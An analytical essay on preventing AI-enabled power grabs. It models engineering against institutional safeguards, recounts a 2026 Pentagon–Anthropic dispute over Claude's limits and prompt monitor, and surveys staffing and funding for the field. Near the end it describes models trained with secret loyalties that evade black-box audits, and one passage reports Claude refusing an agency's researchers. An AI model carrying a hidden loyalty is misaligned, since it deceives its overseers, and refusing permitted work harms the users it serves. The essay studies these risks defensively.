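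There is also a case that engineering and institutional measures are substitutes, meaning each is worth less when the other is strong. In 2024, South Korea's lawmakers, helped by soldiers who enforced martial law half-heartedly, defeated it without any AI safeguards, and adding some would have made little difference that night. Conversely, requiring three people to approve any copy of a model's weights can stop a foreign thief whom no domestic court could try. If either kind of measure can stop an attempt alone, people could work on whichever is easier to build.

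The two arguments are about different kinds of institutional work. Engineering measures complement the kind that keeps them in place, as when a contract forbids the customer to retrain a model. They substitute for the kind that stops an attempted power grab directly, as when a court halts a programme or officers refuse to march.

### A simple model

Let *a* be the chance that the engineering measures hold if everyone leaves them in place, *b* the chance that institutions prevent their removal, and *c* the chance that institutions stop the attempt anyway. The engineering measures stop the attempt only if they hold and nobody removes them, which has probability *ab*. The attempt succeeds only if the engineering measures fail, with probability 1 − *ab*, and the institutions also fail to stop it, with probability 1 − *c*. The chance of stopping it is therefore

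P = 1 − (1 − *ab*)(1 − *c*) = *c* + *ab*(1 − *c*).

The marginal value of each term is how fast P rises when that term rises and the other two stay fixed. In the second form of the equation, *a* appears only in *ab*(1 − *c*), so its marginal value is *b*(1 − *c*). Likewise, the marginal value of *b* is *a*(1 − *c*). The parts of P that contain *c* add up to *c*(1 − *ab*), so the marginal value of *c* is 1 − *ab*. P is linear in each term when the other two stay fixed, so these values hold for large improvements as well as small ones.

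The table works through two invented cases.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Chance of stopping the attempt | Marginal value of *a* | Marginal value of *b* | Marginal value of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards, easily removed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.344 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Weak safeguards, better protected | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

In the first case, raising *b* by ten percentage points raises the chance of stopping the attempt by 4.8 points, while the same improvement in *a* adds 2.4. In the second case, improving *a* adds 4 points and improving *b* adds 1.6. The same improvement always adds more when made to the weaker of the two, because the marginal values of *a* and *b* are in the ratio *b* to *a*. If *b* is zero, better engineering adds nothing, and if *a* is zero, there is nothing worth protecting.

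Under these formulas, both sides have a point, because the marginal value of engineering, *b*(1 − *c*), rises with *b* and falls with *c*. Someone who expects courts and soldiers to stop nearly every coup should care less about refusals than someone who expects courts and soldiers to fail.

In both cases, *c* has the highest marginal value, because it works whether or not the safeguards survive. But if *a* and *b* were both 0.9 and *c* were still 0.2, *c* would have the lowest marginal value, at 0.19 compared with 0.72 for each of the others. Marginal value also measures only the benefit of raising a probability, and raising *c* by one point may take far more people and money than raising *a* by one point.

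These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *c*, and they would differ between a general and a chief executive, as the earlier comparison of power-seekers suggests. The model also assumes that the three are independent, which is least realistic when one person controls both the engineering and the institutions.

If a president appoints both the engineers and the officials who are supposed to protect their work, *b* is zero, and in the first case the chance of stopping him falls from 34.4% to 20%, however good the safeguards are. If he also controls the courts, the police and the army, the chance falls to zero. Giving someone else a say over removing the model's refusals would help, but improving the refusals would not.

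Averages can hide this problem. Suppose that half of all power-seekers have captured the institutions, so that *b* and *c* are both zero, while the other half face institutions with *b* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.4. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, as in the first case. But with *a* at 0.6, the chance of stopping an attempt is zero for the first half and 61.6% for the second. The overall chance is therefore 30.8%, lower than the 34.4% calculated from the average values of *b* and *c*.

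The model also leaves out how engineering helps institutions. Logs and attestation give a judge or a legislative committee evidence to act on, so better engineering can raise *c* directly. If each ten-point improvement in *a* also raised *c* by two points in the first case, the chance of stopping the attempt would rise by about 4 points instead of 2.4. Refusals alone would do little to raise *c*, but records that an outside body can read would do more.

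### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The lawsuits were about whether the government had unlawfully punished the company, not about a planned power grab. But the dispute is the best available test of how contracts, engineering and courts work together, because it involved surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision, both of which would help a leader carry out a self-coup. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

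American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, a monitor that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

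The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technologically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Claude's training might have led it to refuse some requests, but the two prohibitions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

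In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, AI could combine millions of separate records that an agency might lawfully hold but its staff would never have time to combine.

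On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

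Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, after repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Up to this point, the contract alone had protected Anthropic's limits, because the company could decline to sign new terms.

### The blacklisting and the rival suppliers

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and other agencies followed within days.

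On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Congress created this power mainly to let the Pentagon keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive systems. Section 3252, the statute at issue in Lin's court, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system through the supplier's products.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). Under Hegseth's January order, rivals' contracts would need the any-lawful-use clause too. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor hours after losing a customer to it, so his remark is weak evidence of what the layer could do. A working technical layer might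 restrain the military better than a clause whose compliance Anthropic could not check. But under an any-lawful-use contract, officials could demand that the supplier remove any layer that blocked something lawful.

Neither Anthropic's contract nor Claude's engineering could keep the limits in place if the Pentagon changed suppliers. The government went well beyond using its power as a customer when it threatened Anthropic's other business. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. A smaller supplier might have given in before any judge heard the case.

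Even so, Anthropic had some leverage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

### What the California court protected

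Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. The administration then removed its labels and cleared government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The order protected the company from punishment, which neither the contract nor the engineering could do. But it expressly did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching suppliers, so the two limits were as easy to avoid as before.

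Much of the case concerned whether Anthropic could control Claude after delivery. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a court declaration that once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts either. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic could replace it only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving.

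The government offered no evidence against this account. In a 17 March declaration, Michael claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risks of future updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin noted that the Pentagon decided when to install any new version and that its own audit had found no wrongdoing.

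Not having a remote off-switch helped Anthropic here. With one, the company could have enforced its two limits during an operation, but the government would have had a much better argument that the company was a danger. A supplier that wants its limits to survive in court therefore has a reason not to build the tools that would enforce them.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond before the designation. She also found that the designation broke the statute, because Section 3252 is about covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had not given Congress the required discussion of less intrusive measures. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's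 intelligence under secretary but came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. She also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The ruling is a strong defence of a supplier's right to argue with its customer in public, but it does not limit what the customer may do with another supplier's model.

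The government had appealed the March injunction, but the appeals court for the western states paused the appeal at both sides' request. Observers expected the government to appeal the August ruling too. After the separate decision in Washington described below, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported that the permanent injunction was in place and that the California case had seen no further action.

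### The second designation and the appeals court in Washington

Anthropic challenged Hegseth's designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April a three-judge panel declined to pause it. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Defence contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, even though Lin had blocked Hegseth's other designation.

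At a hearing in May, the judges showed little interest in remote control. Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about the "kill switch" and asked whether the Pentagon could still worry that the model was unpredictable (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

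The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access after delivery. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", so the majority could disagree with the Pentagon's critics without contradicting Lin's reading of Section 3252. The majority disagreed with Lin about motive, concluding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the company's public campaigning played no part.

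The majority relied on actual refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges accepted the Pentagon's concern that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Lin had described what appears to be the same agency episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and had given it little weight. Staff there were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem promptly once it knew.

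Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed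 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Unless the full court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Claude's trained tendency to refuse some requests is an engineering measure, and it affected the outcome of this case, but as evidence against Anthropic.

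### The government's argument, and what Congress left open

The government's argument is stronger than its conduct was. Elected officials and the laws that Congress passes are supposed to decide what the military may do, and a company has no mandate to add its own restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". At a July hearing, Justice Department lawyers said that AI models were too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it would evaluate physical hardware.

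People who worry about power grabs should take part of this seriously, because a hidden rule in a military model is dangerous whoever wrote it. But the Pentagon already tests each version of Claude before installing it, and Anthropic had stated both of its limits in the contract. The word "lawful" in the government's position is more troubling, because during a self-coup the president's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful, and the courts might not rule until it was over.

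The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that Congress had left limits on AI surveillance to companies. If AI-driven surveillance of the whole population is dangerous, Congress could prohibit it for every agency and supplier. Without such a law, Americans' protection depends on which company wins the contract, what its executives believe at the time, and how much money they are willing to lose. Anthropic did not ask a judge in either of its lawsuits to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and neither ruling settled the question.

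A statute would also fix a weakness that the D.C. Circuit's ruling creates. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because its model refuses some orders, a supplier that trains stronger refusals is more likely to lose the contract to one that doesn't. Raising *a* then lowers *b*. If *c* is 0.2 and a supplier improves *a* from 0.2 to 0.6, but the greater risk of replacement cuts *b* from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of stopping an attempt falls from 28% to about 25%. If the law required every supplier's model to refuse the same orders, the government could not avoid those refusals by switching suppliers.

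If a law only banned the two uses, nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether it was complying, which was also Anthropic's problem. Claude Gov's monitor already records a risk score for each prompt. Congress could require the Pentagon to keep such scores and the prompts behind them, and let a judge or an inspector from Congress's own audit office read them. Engineers would have to make the records hard to alter and fast to search, and lawyers would have to write rules for secret operations. Without the records, a judge enforcing the ban would have to rely mostly on the Pentagon's account of what it had done.

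## How many people and how much money each kind of work has

How much one more person adds to engineering or institutional work depends partly on how many people already do it. If 30 engineers are looking for ways to detect secret loyalties, they have probably started with the most promising methods, so the next engineer will have to choose from the rest.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

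80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* recommends working on problems that are large in scale, tractable and neglected. Scale is how much harm a problem could do, tractability is how much of that harm extra effort would prevent, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. For example, 80,000 Hours ranks pandemics above climate change partly because philanthropists give about $1 billion a year to pandemic prevention and $6–10 billion a year to climate.

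When 80,000 Hours applies the rule to extreme power concentration, it judges the problem potentially very large and highly neglected. It is much less sure how tractable the problem is, because too few people have tried anything for anyone to know what works.

The rule becomes more precise with an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. Suppose *n* people working on an approach reduce the risk by *k* × ln(*n*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is a constant for that approach. Each doubling of the workforce then reduces the risk by the same amount, *k* × ln(2), or about 0.69*k*. Going from 30 people to 60 reduces the risk as much as going from 300 to 600, which takes ten times as many recruits.

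The value of one more person is the slope of that curve, which is *k*/*n*. Neglectedness is the 1/*n*, and *k* combines scale with tractability. Take two approaches with the same *k*:

- With *n* = 30, one more person is worth *k*/30, or 0.033*k*.
- With *n* = 300, one more person is worth *k*/300, or 0.0033*k*.

A newcomer to the smaller field achieves ten times as much as a newcomer to the larger one. But if the larger field were ten times as tractable, its constant would be 10*k*, and one more person there would be worth 10*k*/300, or *k*/30, the same as in the smaller field.

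Tenfold differences in tractability are plausible. 80,000 Hours describes data on health treatments in which the best were about ten times as cost-effective as the average and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Errors in the original analysis exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments were still far ahead after researchers corrected the errors. Nobody has comparable data on preventing coups, but if engineering and institutional work differ in tractability by anything like this much, comparing headcounts could be badly misleading.

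The logarithm is only a convenient assumption. If the value of one more person is instead inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, the newcomer to the field of 30 achieves about three times as much as the newcomer to the field of 300. If it is inversely proportional to the square of *n*, they achieve a hundred times as much. The formula also breaks down for very small fields. It makes the first person almost infinitely valuable, but a lone engineer with no colleagues to check the work and no company willing to install it may achieve very little.

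Expected growth in the number of people in a field also matters to someone planning a ten-year career. If a field of 30 people grows to 90 within a year, most of that career will be worth about *k*/90 a year rather than *k*/30.

### Published headcounts

In its profile of extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours says it knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, with fewer doing so full time. Some of them study how AI could concentrate wealth or distort public debate, so the count covers more than power grabs. The profile's funding figures date from September 2025.

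A researcher's informal estimate, posted on an online forum in 2026, is lower, at perhaps a dozen people full time. The researcher named three organisations, Forethought, Formation Research and their own, EuroSafeAI, along with scattered work elsewhere. This is one person's impression, but it fits a September 2025 list of AI safety organisations, which puts Forethought at eight full-time staff and Formation Research at two. Counting organisations also misses people who work on the problem elsewhere, such as Andrew Hall, who tested how models respond to authoritarian requests, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who made proposals for law-following AI.

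80,000 Hours says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other risks from AI have tens of people each. Control means keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned.

The September 2025 list has a similar total, with about 620 full-time staff at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The same person estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from 3 to about 1.3.

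The numbers for individual organisations can be far off in either direction. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group listed at 10, said 18 would be closer. Someone from a Cambridge research centre listed at 25 said perhaps a quarter of its staff worked on relevant topics. The numbers also leave out researchers who do safety work without calling it that.

None of these counts separates engineering from institutional work on power grabs. With so few people, misclassifying a few could distort even a careful split. If 12 people are divided six and six, one more person is equally valuable on either side under the 1/*n* rule. If three of the six counted as institutional are actually doing engineering, the split is nine to three, and one more person is worth three times as much on the institutional side. This mistake could easily happen with a group like Formation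 Research, which began with a wide interest in ways that power could become permanently fixed, then decided to concentrate on building test models with secret loyalties.

### Money for work on power concentration

80,000 Hours wrote in September 2025 that it knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth up to $4 million, but that more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, invited proposals for that round in 2024 and has now allocated the funds. Its page *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* reports 13 awards.

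The awards in the institute's notices were uneven. *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) lists a recommended award of $1,661,750, more than three times the $500,000 at the top of the range the institute had expected for one project. *Institute for Security and Technology* lists $242,981 and *Formation Research* lists $80,300. If the programme stayed within $4 million, the other ten projects shared at most about $2 million.

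OpenMined's project would let news organisations and other data owners charge AI companies for each query while keeping control of their data. It is an engineering project, but it addresses economic power and would do little to stop a general from seizing power. Of eight other projects in the programme, two are also engineering: one on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from downloadable models, and one that simulates manipulation on social media. Five are institutional, including two journalism projects and a framework for competition regulators. Formation Research's project is mixed, covering both forecasts of how power might become fixed and a benchmark for AI systems. The project most relevant to power grabs is probably a review of surveillance laws that draws on research into emergency powers.

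The engineering side received most of the money that can be traced to particular projects because of one grant on a different problem. Using the programme's dollars to measure *n* would therefore greatly overstate the funding for engineering against power grabs.

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call focuses more narrowly on AI-enabled power concentration. Longview expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals for projects that worked. It also offered individuals career funding, usually for about three months, for things like training, a sabbatical or a move from another field. Applications closed on 2 July 2026, and Longview had announced no awards on the call's page by 26 November.

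Longview has not published a total budget, but even a modest round of grants could greatly enlarge the field. If one person costs $200,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads, the smallest typical grant would pay for half a person for a year and the largest for ten. Ten grants could support from five people to a hundred. If only a dozen people now work full time in the field, a hundred more would multiply that number by about nine, and under the 1/*n* rule the value of adding one more person would fall to about a ninth.

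Some of that money would go to people who already do this work, so the field would grow by less. Hiring also takes time, and a grant that pays for an academic to take a term off teaching adds to the field only temporarily.

### Sorting Longview's twelve areas

Longview's call lists twelve priority areas, a rough guide to what one funder in this field thinks is worth funding. The table sorts each area by the kind of safeguard its suggested projects would mainly produce. An area is "mixed" if it needs substantial technical and institutional work, or if its projects could serve either kind of safeguard.

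| Longview's priority area | Kind of work | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Mixed | Studies of threats guide both kinds of work |
| Situation monitoring | Institutional | Investigators and lawyers track governments and AI companies |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Engineering | Detection methods, fingerprints and access controls |
| Company policies | Mixed | Commitments need drafting, and safeguards need installing |
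| Law-following AI | Mixed | Lawyers settle the hard cases and engineers train the models |
| Oversight of government AI | Mixed | Watchdogs need legal powers and auditing software |
| Autonomous weapons | Mixed | Command structures need both rules and technical controls |
| Mass surveillance | Institutional | Mostly statutes and disclosure requirements |
| Political economy | Institutional | Tax, redistribution and ownership |
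| AI tools for citizens | Engineering | Benchmarks, discussion platforms and personal AI delegates |
| Computing power in democracies | Institutional | Analysis of which countries should host data centres |
| Field-building | Mixed | Training and events for people from any discipline |

That makes two engineering areas, four institutional and six mixed, though another person could reasonably classify several of them differently. Building data centres is engineering, for example, but Longview asks for research on where countries should build them, and the safeguard works by dividing control among governments. Oversight of government AI leans institutional because its projects on procurement rules, records requirements and training for watchdogs outnumber its technical ones.

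Foundational research, company policies, oversight and autonomous weapons are mixed areas that probably lean institutional. Counting them as institutional would make eight institutional areas and two engineering ones, with law-following AI and field-building still in the middle. The people Longview hoped would apply for career funding lean the same way. Of the ten profiles it describes, five come from law, government, national security, economics or journalism, one is a technical AI researcher, and four, such as a founder or a post-doctoral researcher, could come from many backgrounds.

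None of this shows where the money will go, because Longview says the areas are in no order of priority and gives no budget for each. One large grant for detecting secret loyalties could cost more than ten legal studies. The sorting does show that much of the work is both technical and institutional. 80,000 Hours also lists all its possible technical solutions again under policies, presumably because a law could require them.

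### People who already do related work

Roughly a few dozen people say they work on this problem, not counting the many who reduce the risk while working on something else.

Security engineers at AI companies try to keep thieves from copying model weights. Their safeguards also help prevent power grabs if they apply to executives. Alignment auditors and engineers who design chips for attestation help prevent power grabs too.

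The institutional side includes inspectors general, legislative staff, election lawyers, military lawyers, civil liberties groups and journalists. US offices of inspectors general alone have employed more than 10,000 people in recent years. Most of them never deal with AI, but the few who audit a police database may do as much to prevent a self-coup as someone who works on power concentration full-time. AI policy organisations are closer to the subject, though many of their staff work on other dangers, such as biological weapons.

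Funders also spend much more on this neighbouring work. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has announced 60 grants and has £27 million in total support. It funds research on making AI systems follow human intent and stay under human control. Some of that research could help auditors find secret loyalties, though better alignment can also help a plotter.

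On the institutional side, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes grants from a joint programme of several American foundations, including $500,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, for advocacy and work with legislators and regulators. Ford separately approved $367,500 in November 2025 for the AI Now Institute to study the dangers of concentrated power in technology companies (*General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, 2025). The AI Now grant is more than four times what Formation Research received from the Future of Life Institute, but people searching for funding on "AI-enabled coups" would probably miss it.

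The £27 million for engineering is worth about twice the $18 million for institutional work, but these sums are a poor measure of how much money each kind of work has. Each is a single programme that happens to be public. The first covers all of alignment, and the second includes AI's effects on labour and the climate. Neither funder reports how much of its money is relevant to power grabs.

How funding for the two kinds of work compares depends heavily on which organisations are chosen as examples. In the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of wealthy technology donors, three organisations working on protected hardware and the security of AI systems (Trustless TEE, TamperSec and Security Level 5) received about $2.2 million in total. Three institutional organisations (the Centre for the Governance of AI, the AI & Democracy Foundation and the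 whistleblower support group Psst.org) received about $1.1 million. These totals exclude sums that the fund lists separately with a special mark.

The apparent two-to-one advantage for engineering depends on which organisations are counted. Adding two legal organisations from the same round, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Legal Safety Lab, brings the institutional total to about $2.7 million, more than the engineering total. Adding other engineering groups on the list could reverse the result again. Forethought, whose report on coups did much to define the subject, received $103,000 in the 2025 round, less than any of these eight organisations received in 2026.

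### Comparing the two sides

The published figures support three comparisons, each with a wider idea of what counts.

| What counts | Engineering | Institutional | Difference under the 1/*n* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work specifically on AI-enabled power concentration | Part of a few dozen | Part of a few dozen | Unknown, because nobody has split the count |
| Closely related work at AI safety organisations | About 240 | About 220 | Almost none |
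| All work at AI safety organisations | About 620 | About 490 | Institutional work about 1.3 times as valuable |

The figures of 240 and 220 are sums of categories in the September 2025 list. The engineering figure covers staff who test models, study how they work internally or work on AI security, because these skills are the most useful for audits and tamper protection. The institutional figure covers staff at organisations in the governance category, including about 50 people at the European Union's AI Office. Both figures include many people who have never worked on power grabs, and the difference between them is much smaller than the likely errors.

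All three rows use the same *k* for both kinds of work. If institutional work is 1.3 times as neglected but only half as tractable, engineering ranks higher.

Counting people outside AI safety organisations would probably make the institutional side much larger, but a raw headcount would then be useless. Nearly every judge and police lawyer does something to keep governments within the law, and counting each as one full person would make adding one more specialist in military AI procurement seem almost worthless. A better *n* weights each person by the share of their work that reduces this risk.

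Here is an invented example. Suppose each side has 15 specialists. Engineering also has 1,000 people in related jobs, and institutional work has 100,000.

- If a fifth of the related engineering work counts, engineering has 15 + 200 = 215 people. If only a twentieth counts, it has 15 + 50 = 65.
- If one part in a thousand of the related institutional work counts, institutional work has 15 + 100 = 115 people. If one part in a hundred counts, it has 15 + 1,000 = 1,015.

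Engineering is almost twice as crowded as institutional work using the first figure for each, but institutional work is about 16 times as crowded as engineering using the second. Both comparisons count the same specialists and related workers, and only the weights differ. Nobody has measured those weights, and they would depend on who is seeking power.

Totals for a whole side can also hide big differences between tasks. Hundreds of lawyers and lobbyists may be working on state AI laws while almost nobody drafts orders about which robots an army may use against its own citizens. Many engineers study how to get models to refuse harmful requests, but probably far fewer are building an independent registry of model fingerprints. Dividing *k* by the size of the whole side would treat crowded and nearly empty tasks as equally neglected.

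Some of the missing numbers are unlikely to become public soon. AI companies do not publish how many of their security staff guard against their own executives rather than outside hackers. Armies and intelligence agencies have their own auditors and lawyers, and some of their work is secret. Private donors can fund projects without announcing them, and the 80,000 Hours profile mentions private money without giving an amount. Even the narrow count could therefore be too low, especially for engineering if most of the uncounted staff work inside companies.

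## How to choose where to work

Headcounts are too rough for one person to choose a job by, so the published advice relies mostly on judgement. The advisers disagree, partly because they worry about different power-seekers and partly because they expect to have different amounts of time.

### What the advisers recommend

80,000 Hours gives the most cautious advice. It ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but for now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind in the work they already do. Its reasons are that few jobs address the problem directly, it knows of no intervention it would confidently recommend to large numbers of people, and clumsy work could make things worse. For people who are well placed to help, it thinks working directly on the problem is probably the best option.

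Keeping the risk of a power grab in mind can matter a lot in some jobs. A product manager at an AI company might decide whether a government customer's administrator can switch off the logs, and might decide differently after thinking about self-coups. But most people never make a decision like that, so the advice to keep the risk in mind gives them little to do. It also leaves nobody responsible for measures that need years of full-time work, such as an independent registry of model fingerprints.

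For specialists, 80,000 Hours suggests four agendas: law-following AI, alignment audits and protection against tampering, AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, and policies that distribute power over AI. It describes the last as less clearly defined than the others.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call on machine-learning researchers to make secret loyalties a priority. Their agenda for Forethought sorts loyalties by whether a model waits for a specific trigger or constantly looks for opportunities, and by whether it takes one fixed action or chooses its own. So far, researchers have deliberately built only narrow versions. Nobody knows whether current methods could produce a model that chooses when and how to act.

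Even narrow loyalties are hard to find by questioning a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers planted loyalties in models of three sizes and gave auditors five levels of access and information. The auditors did better once they knew whom the model served, but their success rate stayed low. Monitoring the training data reliably picked out the poisoned examples. However, Forethought warns in its agenda that a model can also pick up a behaviour from data that looks harmless.

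These results only partly support the call for more researchers. Weak audits leave plenty of room for improvement, but they might stay weak, and an engineer who gets a company to keep complete training records could achieve more than another team of auditors. The agenda also suits people who worry more about company heads or foreign states than about a president, who could openly order obedient robots and wouldn't need a secret loyalty.

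A researcher with a technical background, who posted a map of the problem on LessWrong in 2026, suspects that policy work will be the most effective approach. This is partly because income moves from labour to the owners of capital as AI replaces workers, and governments can tax and regulate while engineers can do little about it. The argument is much weaker for power grabs, because redistributing income doesn't prevent a military coup. The researcher also directs technical people towards military and government systems, where they think the least work has been done. For power grabs, the case for policy depends mainly on whether institutions can keep safeguards in place, which they are better able to do against a company's chief executive than against the president who runs them.

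Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, would start with the period before a power grab. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that power grabs might come at the end of a long, messy period in which institutions change. A plan to protect today's US government from a coup could then be irrelevant, because the plotters might be taking over some new organisation of people and AI systems. She called herself very uncertain, but if she had to pick one area, she would pick public understanding, which includes AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and better information for courts and civil society. These tools would help against several routes to concentrated power. She also said that journalists and judges may matter more as checks than the wider public.

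However, a broad measure, such as a tool that helps judges understand events, might slightly reduce many risks without being decisive against any of them. If South Korea's president had sent obedient robots instead of reluctant soldiers, lawmakers with better information would still have lost. Hadshar also supports more targeted measures, including law-following AI and procurement rules, which she thinks ordinary antitrust or anti-inequality work won't produce by itself.

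### Critics who would slow down or stop AI development

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) argues that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, the usual approach of writing an agenda and funding people to explore it will be too slow to solve problems such as the risk from malevolent actors. This is a serious objection to work on open-ended questions. Lawyers could spend ten years debating how a model should treat an order that a court might later strike down. Some measures, though, mainly need to be put in place. An AI company doesn't have to settle any philosophical question before it requires three approvals for copying its weights, and even an imperfect rule would hinder a plotter.

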